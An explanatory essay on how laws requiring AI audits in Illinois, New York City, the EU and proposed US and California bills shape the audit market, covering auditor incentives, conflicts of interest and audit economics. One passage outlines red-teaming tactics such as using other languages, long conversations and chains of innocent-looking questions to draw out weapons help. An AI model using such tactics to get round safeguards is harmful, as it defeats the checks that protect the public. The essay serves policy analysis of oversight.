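# How laws that require AI audits shape the market for AI evaluation

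## What a required AI audit is, and two things it can be for

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds or uses it, that ends in a report for other people to rely on. Some companies buy audits voluntarily, but a few laws, called audit mandates, now require them. New York City requires an outside bias audit of automated hiring tools. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls a first for a US state AI law. Whether or not these mandates reduce risk, they create paying customers for the firms that sell audits. Those firms may compete to find dangers, or to supply the paperwork that the law requires.

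### Who pays, who chooses and who relies

Four parties have a stake in a required audit. The state writes the mandate but relies on someone else's report, usually because it lacks the staff to inspect every system. The audited company pays for the report, and in most arrangements it also picks the auditor and controls how much the auditor can see. The auditor is paid for the work and would like to be hired again the next year. The public (such as job applicants whom a hiring tool screens out, or people whom a criminal could hurt with a chatbot's help) has no part in the deal but bears much of the harm if the report is wrong.

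This resembles a house sale in which the seller hires the surveyor. A buyer would want to hear about any damp, but a seller mostly wants a report that lets the sale go through, and may look for a surveyor known for writing one. When audited companies do this, it is called auditor shopping. The public has most reason to fear a false pass, which is a report that a system meets the requirement when it does not. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that auditors want to keep large clients, and that this incentive may be stronger for a small auditor because one client makes up more of its revenue.

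*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways to pay for audits: insurers could pay, a regulator could run a common fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. The paper doesn't recommend any of them yet because so few people have tested them.

### Audits, evaluations and certificates

People in this field use its terms inconsistently. The firmest definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard for the testing and certification trades. Its broadest term, conformity assessment, covers any demonstration that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. An audit is one way to demonstrate this. The auditor gathers information and judges objectively how far the requirements are met, so someone must set the requirements before the audit begins. Certification is a third party's statement that the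 product, process or organisation passed. Accreditation is a similar statement that the certifier is competent and impartial enough to do the job.

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Evaluation does not need a requirement to check against, so an evaluator can find out what a model can do even if no one has decided what it should do.

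Audits are also classified by who does them, but the terms vary. ISO/IEC calls work "first-party" when the company does it or an outside consultant does it under the company's control. "Third-party" work is done by someone who is independent of the company and has no interest in the product as a user. *Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, follows a common usage in AI policy and calls a reviewer who has a contract with the company "second-party". An auditor hired by the company can therefore be a third party under the ISO/IEC definition and a second party in AI policy writing.

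A simple way to classify AI evaluations is by the evaluator's relationship to the company. Some are done internally, some are contracted to an outside firm that the company pays but that keeps its own judgement, and some are done by people with no contract, such as academics who test a public product. A mandate like Illinois's requires companies to pay for the contracted kind.

Contracted work can count as independent in a narrow sense. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and uses a separate term, impartiality, for freedom from conflicts of interest. An auditor who depends on one client's fees could therefore be independent but struggle to be impartial. Bogen suggests looking at who decides which systems the reviewer examines, who sets the questions, who controls publication, and whether the reviewer hopes for a long relationship with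 the client. She also notes that METR, a non-profit that has tested models together with leading AI developers, has warned against treating that work as meaningful oversight.

### Checking a promise and looking for danger

Suppose two auditors are examining a chatbot company that has published a safety plan. In the plan, the company promises to test each new model before release to see whether it gives useful advice to someone trying to build a weapon, and to hold the model back if its score crosses a certain threshold.

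The first auditor does a compliance audit, which examines whether the company met stated requirements. She asks for the test records and checks that the company ran the test before the release date, that it tested the same model it released, and that the score was below the limit. She also interviews the engineers and may rerun the test.

The second auditor puts the plan aside and spends his weeks trying to get dangerous answers out of the model by any method that works. He tries other languages, very long conversations, and series of innocent-looking questions whose answers are dangerous when combined. If the promised test consists of single questions in English, he may find dangerous answers that it could never have revealed. This is risk discovery, a search for harmful behaviour or weaknesses, including ones that no requirement covers.

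The first auditor can conclude whether the company kept its promise. In a sample finding from Brundage and colleagues, auditors repeat the company's own tests and report that they "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". She cannot conclude that the model is safe, because the test may be a poor one. An adequacy review, which Homewood and colleagues distinguish from a compliance review, assesses whether the plan is good enough.

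If the second auditor finds a harmful answer, he has proved that the danger exists. If he finds nothing, he knows only that his own search didn't find it. Brundage and colleagues' sample wording for a short engagement limits the claim accordingly, saying "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence" of a given ability. API access means sending the model questions through an external interface, without seeing its inner workings. They add that an audit of this depth would miss abilities that take sophisticated prompting to bring out. The auditor also doesn't learn whether the company kept its word, since it may have skipped the promised test and been lucky.

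A compliance audit covers a known list of questions and ends when they are answered, so a firm can quote a price for it and a client can guess the result. Risk discovery has no clear end point, and its most valuable result is one the paying client would not want published.

Most real work falls between the two auditors. Bogen arranges AI assessments on a scale from exploratory, where the assessor follows any harm that turns up, to specific, where the assessor measures one thing against one benchmark. New York City's hiring law is at the specific end. It requires an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one demographic group divided by the highest rate for any group. An assessment's place on the scale doesn't depend on who does it, since a company's own staff could explore freely and an outside firm could compute a single ratio.

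A familiar label such as "red-teaming", which means attacking a system to make it misbehave, can refer to either kind of audit. Bogen writes that a company needs a broad mix of testers with free rein if it wants to discover unforeseen harms. It may do better with a few specialists and a fixed protocol when checking a particular safeguard. A law that requires only "red-teaming" could therefore result in either kind of audit.

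### What a compliance audit is good for

The first auditor's work is useful too, because outsiders usually cannot tell whether a developer follows its own safety plan. According to Homewood and colleagues, the developer's directors and senior managers often cannot tell either. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to management. Some of the benefit also comes before the audit starts, because people tend to do better work when they expect one.

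A required audit also creates records, because a company has to keep the test results it must show an auditor. A regulator or a court can ask for those records later, and can act much more easily on a documented broken promise than on a general suspicion.

Narrow measurement can also lead companies to improve their systems. Bogen cites Gender Shades, a study that compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis systems across gender and skin tone. Its researchers credit that single, well-defined comparison with getting three major providers to substantially reduce the disparities. Open-ended searches are easier to dismiss as lacking rigour, and whoever runs one can steer it away from awkward topics.

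But a compliance audit can be no better than the promise it checks. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, described its own risk thresholds as "speculative", and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. An auditor could not find Anthropic in breach of that second statement, because "may" doesn't commit it to anything. Homewood and colleagues, who quote both passages, warn that reviews of commitments this vague could turn into box-ticking. It also seems to follow that a company that expects an audit has a reason to promise less. The remedy is to write better requirements, which can include risk discovery. If the chatbot maker had promised to let outsiders attack the model freely for two months, the first auditor's checklist would have included the second auditor's work.

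The Illinois audit is mostly of the first kind. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, assess its internal controls and identify material deviations, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Readers of the auditor's report may still mistake the audit for the second kind. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap: the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which is much more than the auditor has agreed to do.

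### Would companies buy audits without a law?

One reason the law might have to require audits, even if they are useful, is that customers can't easily see quality. A careful developer spends more on safety than a careless one, but both can publish the same reassuring statements, so customers have no way to reward the careful one for the extra spending. Brundage and colleagues call this adverse selection and see audits as a solution. But audits have the same problem, because a customer who cannot judge a model is unlikely to be able to judge an audit report on it.

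The other reason is that much of the harm falls on people who are neither the company nor its customers. A small piece of arithmetic, with invented figures apart from the price, shows how much this can matter. Say an audit costs *c*, and has a probability *p* of finding a flaw that the company then fixes. The flaw would have done harm *H*, of which the company itself would have borne a share *s* through lawsuits and lost business. Say also that having the report is worth *m* in extra sales or cheaper insurance. The company buys the audit if

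*p* × *s* × *H* + *m* > *c*

whereas society gains from the audit whenever *p* × *H* > *c*. For the lightest audits of a frontier developer, Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate a price of $300,000 to $600,000, so take *c* as $500,000. Let *p* be 1%, *H* $1 billion and *s* 2%. The audit prevents $10 million of expected harm, but only $200,000 of that would have landed on the company. Unless the report brings in another $300,000, the company does not buy.

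It may also prefer not to know. Company lawyers sometimes resist written assessments, Bogen reports, because an investigator could demand them later.

The case against a mandate is that *m* can be large. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, set out a plan for a competitive industry selling evidence about AI systems to anyone who needed to trust them. Regulators would help, mainly by setting requirements that assurance firms could check, but much of the demand was to come from buyers and from companies worried about their reputations. Underwriters Laboratories is a precedent. It built a business on testing consumer products because people avoided goods without a trusted mark. Insurers could also be good customers for AI audits, since an insurer that relies on a false pass may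 have to pay the resulting claims. By 2025, Anthropic and the technology company G42 had both promised to commission reviews of their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

This may not go far. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation itself found that demand was limited and concentrated on topics that could embarrass a company. Reputation gives companies a reason to prevent failures when those failures become public and people can trace them. Someone who gets a shock from a faulty kettle knows whose mark was on the box, but a chatbot's contribution to a crime may never be traced. Insurers, for their part, have no financial stake in losses above the policy limit.

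*Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, supports requiring independent evaluations "where warranted". In the agency's consultation, one commenter, Protofect, said that companies have few incentives to buy outside audits unless a law or a client demands them. Opponents said that no mature standards existed to audit against, and the US Chamber of Commerce's technology arm put the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another group considered that modest compared with the cost of developing the systems. The objection about standards seems more serious than the one about cost, because a company that has to buy an audit before anyone has agreed what a good one contains will buy whatever fits the law's wording.

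A third commenter, Farley, thought that market incentives, if they had any effect, would favour lax audits, and took this as a reason for government to step in. But a mandate alone does not remove that incentive. Suppose the law punishes any company without a report, and the chatbot maker in the earlier example can choose between two audits. The thorough one costs $500,000 and has the 1% chance of finding the flaw. The quick one costs $100,000 and has a 0.1% chance. Both satisfy the law, and customers cannot tell them apart. The thorough audit would save the company an extra $180,000 in expected losses but cost an extra $400,000, so the company chooses the quick one, and the public goes without $9 million of expected protection. To change that choice, the state would have to require the thorough audit, take the choice of auditor away from the company, or make somebody pay for a false pass.

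## How the terms of a law decide who buys and what is sold

The kind of audit companies buy depends mostly on a few clauses in the law. These clauses set which companies must buy an audit, how often, what the auditor measures them against, who reads the result, and what a company risks if it gets a bad result or never hires an auditor.

### Who must buy in Illinois, and from when

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing total includes later fine-tuning and other substantial retraining, so a model can cross the threshold after its initial training. The revenue total includes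 affiliates' revenue and revenue unrelated to AI.

Under these tests, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and trained an enormous model doesn't have to buy an audit if it has sold little. A small laboratory that belongs to a rich retailer must buy one if its model is big enough. A bank that runs its business on another company's model is not covered.

The act has several starting dates, so summaries of it differ on when it starts. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from that day large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the agency's costs. From 1 January 2028, large developers must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

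The first audit reports may not appear until 2029. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor and publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer that hired its auditor in December 2028 would therefore seem to have complied for that year.

### What the Illinois auditor has to judge

The act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. An auditor would therefore have no reason under this law to record that a chatbot gave worse medical advice to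 women.

Each large developer must publish and follow a framework, a set of written protocols for managing these risks. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as deciding whether a model is dangerous, protecting it from theft and responding to incidents. The act sets no minimum level of safety, so the developer decides much of what the auditor checks.

The company can also rewrite its framework. Suppose the chatbot maker from the earlier example finds its weapons test inconvenient and replaces it with an easier one. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and fear of embarrassment may deter it from making the change. But if it goes ahead, next year's auditor will check the easier test.

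The state sets other parts of the checklist. The audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the framework duty. That section also requires a developer to publish reports when it releases a model and to send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took that ban seriously would have to compare the company's public claims with its private test results, which could reveal much more than checking dates and signatures.

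At the end of the audit, the auditor must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the Illinois General Assembly did not define. If a developer promised twenty tests and ran nineteen, one auditor could call that substantial compliance and another could say that the missing test was the important one. A company shopping for an auditor would look for the more lenient one. The act reduces this problem somewhat by also requiring the auditor to explain any material deviation and recommend improvements, but the auditor decides which deviations are material.

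The act encourages risk discovery but does not require it. A developer must describe in its framework how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and summarise in its release reports how far outside evaluators took part. It could apparently write that it uses none. If it promises outside testing, it must keep that promise, and the auditor must check whether it has.

California and New York require only this kind of disclosure. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, but lawmakers dropped the clause from the final act. The Illinois audit has no analogue in either state's law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois therefore requires developers to sign a contract with an evaluator every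 year, while California and New York let them decline if they disclose it.

### Who may do the work, and with what access

The Illinois act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It has no licence, register or examination for auditors, so the company that hires an auditor is the first to judge its competence. It is looser here than California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for designating and registering auditors.

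The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to written rules that accountants have developed over decades. Frontier AI auditing has no comparable rules yet. Early auditors will therefore strongly influence what later ones treat as normal, and if the early audits are superficial, a later auditor can cite them as accepted practice.

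The conflict rule bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The rule plainly covers an auditor that owns shares in its client, but it is less clear whether it covers one that also sells the client tax advice or consulting. A developer may not make any part of the fee depend on the audit's result, but it may hire a different auditor the next year if it dislikes the report.

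Access matters as much as independence. The auditor is entitled to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The access clause does not mention interviews with staff or direct use of the model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a developer that wants a narrow audit could reply that the clause covers only documents.

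### Who reads the report, and what a bad one costs

The auditor delivers the report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself. It can remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow. State officials may ask for access to the report, but even then the act gives them only a redacted version.

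The report must still list the people who worked on it, their conflicts of interest and their methods, and the lead auditor must sign it. If a disaster follows a report that found no problems, journalists will know who worked on it. That gives auditors a personal reason to be careful, although the developer could try to redact some of these details as well.

An unfavorable audit report carries no penalty of its own. But a developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks the law, so the auditor may end up writing evidence against its client. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. The same limits apply to a developer that doesn't hire an auditor.

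Those fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in revenue would lose 0.2% of it, or $1 million, to the maximum first fine. If an audit costs $500,000, as in the earlier example, the fine alone justifies buying one only if the company expects at least a 50% chance of paying the maximum. For a repeat violation, that threshold falls to about 17%. Most large developers will probably buy audits anyway, because the law covers so few companies that anyone could notice a missing report.

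### Europe's annual audits of large platforms

The European Union already has a bigger market of this kind, for audits of online platforms. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 regulation, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The European Commission decides which services qualify, and it named the first 19 in April 2023.

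The European auditor has a wider job than the Illinois one. The regulation requires large platforms to assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, and to take reasonable and effective measures against them. The auditor checks compliance with that duty and with many simpler ones, such as giving users a way to report illegal content. An auditor can confirm that a reporting button exists in minutes, but judging whether a change to a recommendation algorithm has made teenagers safer could take a research team a year.

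European auditors must give an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the Commission's detailed rules, one negative conclusion about a single duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one failure gets the same grade as a platform with twenty. Illinois's "substantially complied" is roughly the opposite, because it leaves the auditor room to excuse a serious failure. Negative opinions were common in the first European reports, which platforms published in late 2024, even where the auditor had found most duties met. If most platforms get a negative opinion, it stops embarrassing any of them, and a reader has to go through hundreds of pages to tell them apart.

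A platform that receives anything less than a positive opinion has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to explain how it will carry them out or justify not doing so. The Commission can separately fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the regulation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be $30 million, thirty times Illinois's maximum first fine.

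Large accountancy firms won most of the contracts in the first round of audits. EY audited Meta's platforms and KPMG audited TikTok, while X chose FTI Consulting and the foundation behind Wikipedia chose Holistic AI, a specialist company. A law that requires an opinion on dozens of duties, in a fixed form and by a deadline, suits firms that already produce such opinions. Critics of the first reports complained that auditors had looked harder at whether procedures existed than at whether those procedures reduced harm. Auditors could hardly have avoided this, because there were no agreed measures of harm.

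The European conflict rules are also more specific than those in Illinois. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or the year after the audit, but it can sell unrelated services. It can audit the same platform for at most ten consecutive years.

### The federal bill: two kinds of audit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would make some developers buy two things. The cheaper is an annual compliance audit, with terms copied almost word for word from Illinois's. Every developer above the computing threshold would need this audit if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

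The federal version differs from the Illinois version in some ways. The auditor would check the developer only against the developer's own framework, but the Under Secretary for AI Security, an official in the Department of Commerce, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not comply by promising almost nothing. The auditor would have a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents.

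The more expensive product is an adequacy review, in which an assessor judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough. Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to buy it. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether someone ran a promised test, and two honest assessors could easily disagree.

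Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the assessor must hold a federal licence and report at least every six months. It sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer then has 14 days to tell the assessor what it will do about the recommendations, and the assessor has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the assessor must report again within a week. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to suspend the model.

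The bill also changes what the assessor stands to lose. An assessor would lose its licence if models it approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had already reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Because reporting problems protects the assessor, the rule might encourage assessors to list every weakness they can think of, which would make the serious ones harder to find. Victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue a licensed assessor, because the bill allows claims only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

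Illinois's audit duty starts on a fixed date whether or not any good auditors exist. The federal assessment duty would start a year after the government first licensed an assessor with room to take on a client. This would prevent a rush to hire unqualified firms, but companies would not have to buy assessments if no assessor earned a licence. Congress's audit office would report every year on how many licensed assessors there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were of the AI industry.

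The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary reduce the number of buyers by regulation, but not increase it. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), a summary from one of the bill's sponsors, says the Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds to keep the law aimed at developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. Raising them makes sense if computing gets cheaper and harmless models start to exceed the computing threshold. But if better methods let a company build a dangerous model with less computing, the Under Secretary could not lower that threshold to cover the company.

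The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven had reached the House floor. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

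### California's proposal to assign the evaluators

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes a California bill, introduced on 7 December 2026, that would stop large frontier developers from choosing their own evaluators. The state would instead assign evaluators to work inside each one. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so the bill would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which Illinois leaves out.

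An annual auditor reads a company's records after the fact, while an evaluator embedded in the company could hear about a worrying result the week it appears. But evaluators who are placed there permanently may come to see their hosts as colleagues. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, notes that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it.

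The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the bill a day after its introduction, on the expectation that its technical problems would be fixed. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) hopes and expects that it will pass in similar form. In December 2026 the bill had only just started moving through the legislature.

### Which companies want to be audited, and why

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer told lawmakers in September 2026 that the company supports parts of the federal bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI also supported the two California laws on auditors, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, saying they could add to regulatory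 fragmentation. The announcement of the ASSURE Act names two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors, but no companies.

The mandates described here have thresholds that exempt small companies, so the argument that they burden large companies' smaller rivals is weak. Critics often suspect this motive when a large company asks for regulation of itself, because an audit has a roughly fixed minimum cost, which hurts a small company more. A $500,000 audit is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that barely qualifies in Illinois. The smallest developer that the federal bill would cover could have revenue of only about $17 million a year, and the audit would take 3% of that. But the same developer would be spending over $300 million a year on AI, so the audit would be unlikely to cause its failure. One of the bill's sponsors said that it focuses on a "handful of companies",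 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A better reason for suspicion is what large firms might get in exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft, by Obernolte and Trahan, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. One federal audit could cost a company less than complying with several states' different rules, if it replaced them all. A large developer can also hope to influence the standards, because a regulator looking for "best practices" would naturally look at what the developer already does.

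Large firms disagree about these laws, however. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The proposal put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. If mandates simply helped incumbents, the incumbents would presumably agree about them. It seems more likely that each company favours the version that costs it least compared with its rivals, or that some of them care about the risks. We can't tell which from a company's support for a bill.

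### How much money a mandate creates

The yearly revenue of a required audit market is the number of buyers, multiplied by the audits each must buy in a year, multiplied by the price:

*revenue* = *buyers* × *audits per year* × *price*

Suppose six companies meet the Illinois thresholds and each buys one light audit a year for $500,000. The market is worth $3 million a year. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, that would pay for ten specialists across all the auditors, with nothing left for computing or profit. Ten people could check the six companies' records, but they would struggle to search the companies' models for dangers nobody has thought of yet, especially if the companies release new models every few months.

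More audit laws would enlarge the market less than their number suggests. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Many of those mandates would apply to the same few developers, and one report may satisfy several governments. Illinois already lets a developer comply with its act by complying with a federal law that the state has approved as equivalent, provided that the federal law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. With so few buyers, a legislature can enlarge the market mainly by requiring more frequent or deeper audits.

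Requiring small companies to get audits creates a very different market. The table compares the six developers with 3,000 small businesses that each need one simple audit. The numbers of buyers and auditors are invented, as is the $5,000 price, and the clients are divided equally among the auditors.

| | Six developers, one audit a year | Six developers, three audits a year | 3,000 small businesses, one audit a year |
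|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an audit | $500,000 | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Market revenue | $3 million | $9 million | $15 million |
| Auditors | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Clients per auditor | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Yearly loss if one client leaves | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $5,000 |
| Share of the auditor's revenue | 50% | 50% | 1% |

If clients are equal in size and split evenly among auditors, each client's share of an auditor's revenue is the number of auditors divided by the number of buyers. With three auditors and six frontier developers, that share is 50%, so an auditor that writes a harsh report could lose half its income and may have to dismiss half its staff. Requiring three audits a year instead of one would triple the market but leave the share at 50%. More competition would make auditors more dependent on each client, and with six auditors, each would rely on a single developer for all its revenue.

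A large accountancy firm doesn't depend on a $500,000 audit fee, which is a trivial part of its revenue. But it may also sell the same client, or the client's parent company, $20 million a year of other services. If so, angering the client could lose it far more than the audit fee, unless the law's conflict rule covers those services.

The auditor with 100 small clients can risk offending any one of them. A reputation for strictness is a greater risk, because the next 20 clients may then go elsewhere. At $5,000 an audit, it also has only a few days to spend on each. A regulator could closely read all six reports on the frontier developers every year but is unlikely to read 3,000, so a careless audit is much more likely to go unnoticed in the larger market.

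## New York City's hiring law: what the first AI audit market produced

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law could have created a market of many small buyers, because the city has thousands of employers and software for screening job applicants is common. But by November 2024, researchers who had spent hundreds of hours searching had found 44 audit reports by 11 auditors.

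### Which tools count, and what an employer must do

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reads that phrase narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

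Whether a tool is covered therefore depends on how the employer uses it. Suppose two shops buy the same program for scoring job applications. One bases 60% of its decision on the score and 40% on a manager's opinion, so it needs an audit. The other reverses the weights and doesn't need one, although any bias in the score still affects who gets its jobs. Applicants can't see the weights, and each shop decides for itself whether the law applies.

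A covered employer must have an independent auditor examine a hiring tool no more than a year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day. These requirements apply to employers and employment agencies, not the companies that make the software, although some software companies voluntarily commission audits to reassure customers.

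### The impact ratio

The city also prescribes how auditors calculate the impact ratio. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

The auditor does this for each sex, for each racial or ethnic category in federal employment statistics, and for every combination of the two. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full table has 23 selection rates. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

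Readers usually compare these numbers with 0.8 because of a federal guideline, the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. This is a rule of thumb, so a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. Federal support for enforcement based on adverse impact has weakened. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that such enforcement contradicts the main US statute against employment discrimination.

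Local Law 144 doesn't use the 0.8 threshold or any other. An employer whose tool selects women at a tenth of the rate it selects men complies if it buys the audit, publishes the summary and sends the notices. It doesn't have to repair the tool or stop using it. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but a different agency or a rejected applicant would have to enforce them. Lawmakers relied mainly on publicity, expecting applicants to avoid employers with poor audit results and employers to put pressure on their software suppliers.

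That plan depends on numbers that describe what happens to applicants, and the prescribed numbers often don't. Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. If 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate, and an audit that follows the rules wouldn't show that gap.

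The ratio can also identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. HackerRank, which sells programming tests, had auditors examine a plagiarism detection tool. For that tool, being "selected" means being flagged as a possible cheat. If it flags 20% of men and 10% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.5, which looks like discrimination against women even though the tool flags men at twice the rate.

### Most employers published nothing

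For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. Most of the employers had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

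Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the other 95% were breaking the law, as Wright and colleagues explain. Some employers may use no such tool, or may have decided that their use of one falls outside the law's definition. Some may have notified candidates by email, where the students would not see it. Other explanations are less innocent. Some employers may not have heard of the law, may still have been looking for an auditor, or may have bought an audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. Others may have published the report where the students didn't find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count only the employers who comply.

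When the researchers asked the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Avoiding the tools protects applicants only if whatever replaces them is fairer, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for their human recruiters.

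The companies that the law's narrow scope exempts were partly responsible for it. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that, according to auditors, software sellers and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. During the city's consultation, civil society groups warned that employers would use the words "substantially assist" to declare themselves exempt, but the city kept the wording.

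Employers that are clearly covered may also do better by publishing nothing. If the city counted one violation a day, a year of non-compliance would cost at most $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. In an invented example, publishing a bad ratio adds a 5% chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $1 million, while publishing nothing carries a 1% chance of the full fine, an expected cost of $5,475. The researchers think company lawyers may well reason this way, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. If so, the published audits are the ones with the most flattering results.

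### What the auditors sold

Between July 2023 and January 2024, Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, most of whom worked in the new market. Some of the interviewees' firms prepared companies for audits by organising their data. Others did the calculation and wrote the report, advised clients on what to do about the results, or certified that someone else had done an audit properly. Many firms did more than one of these.

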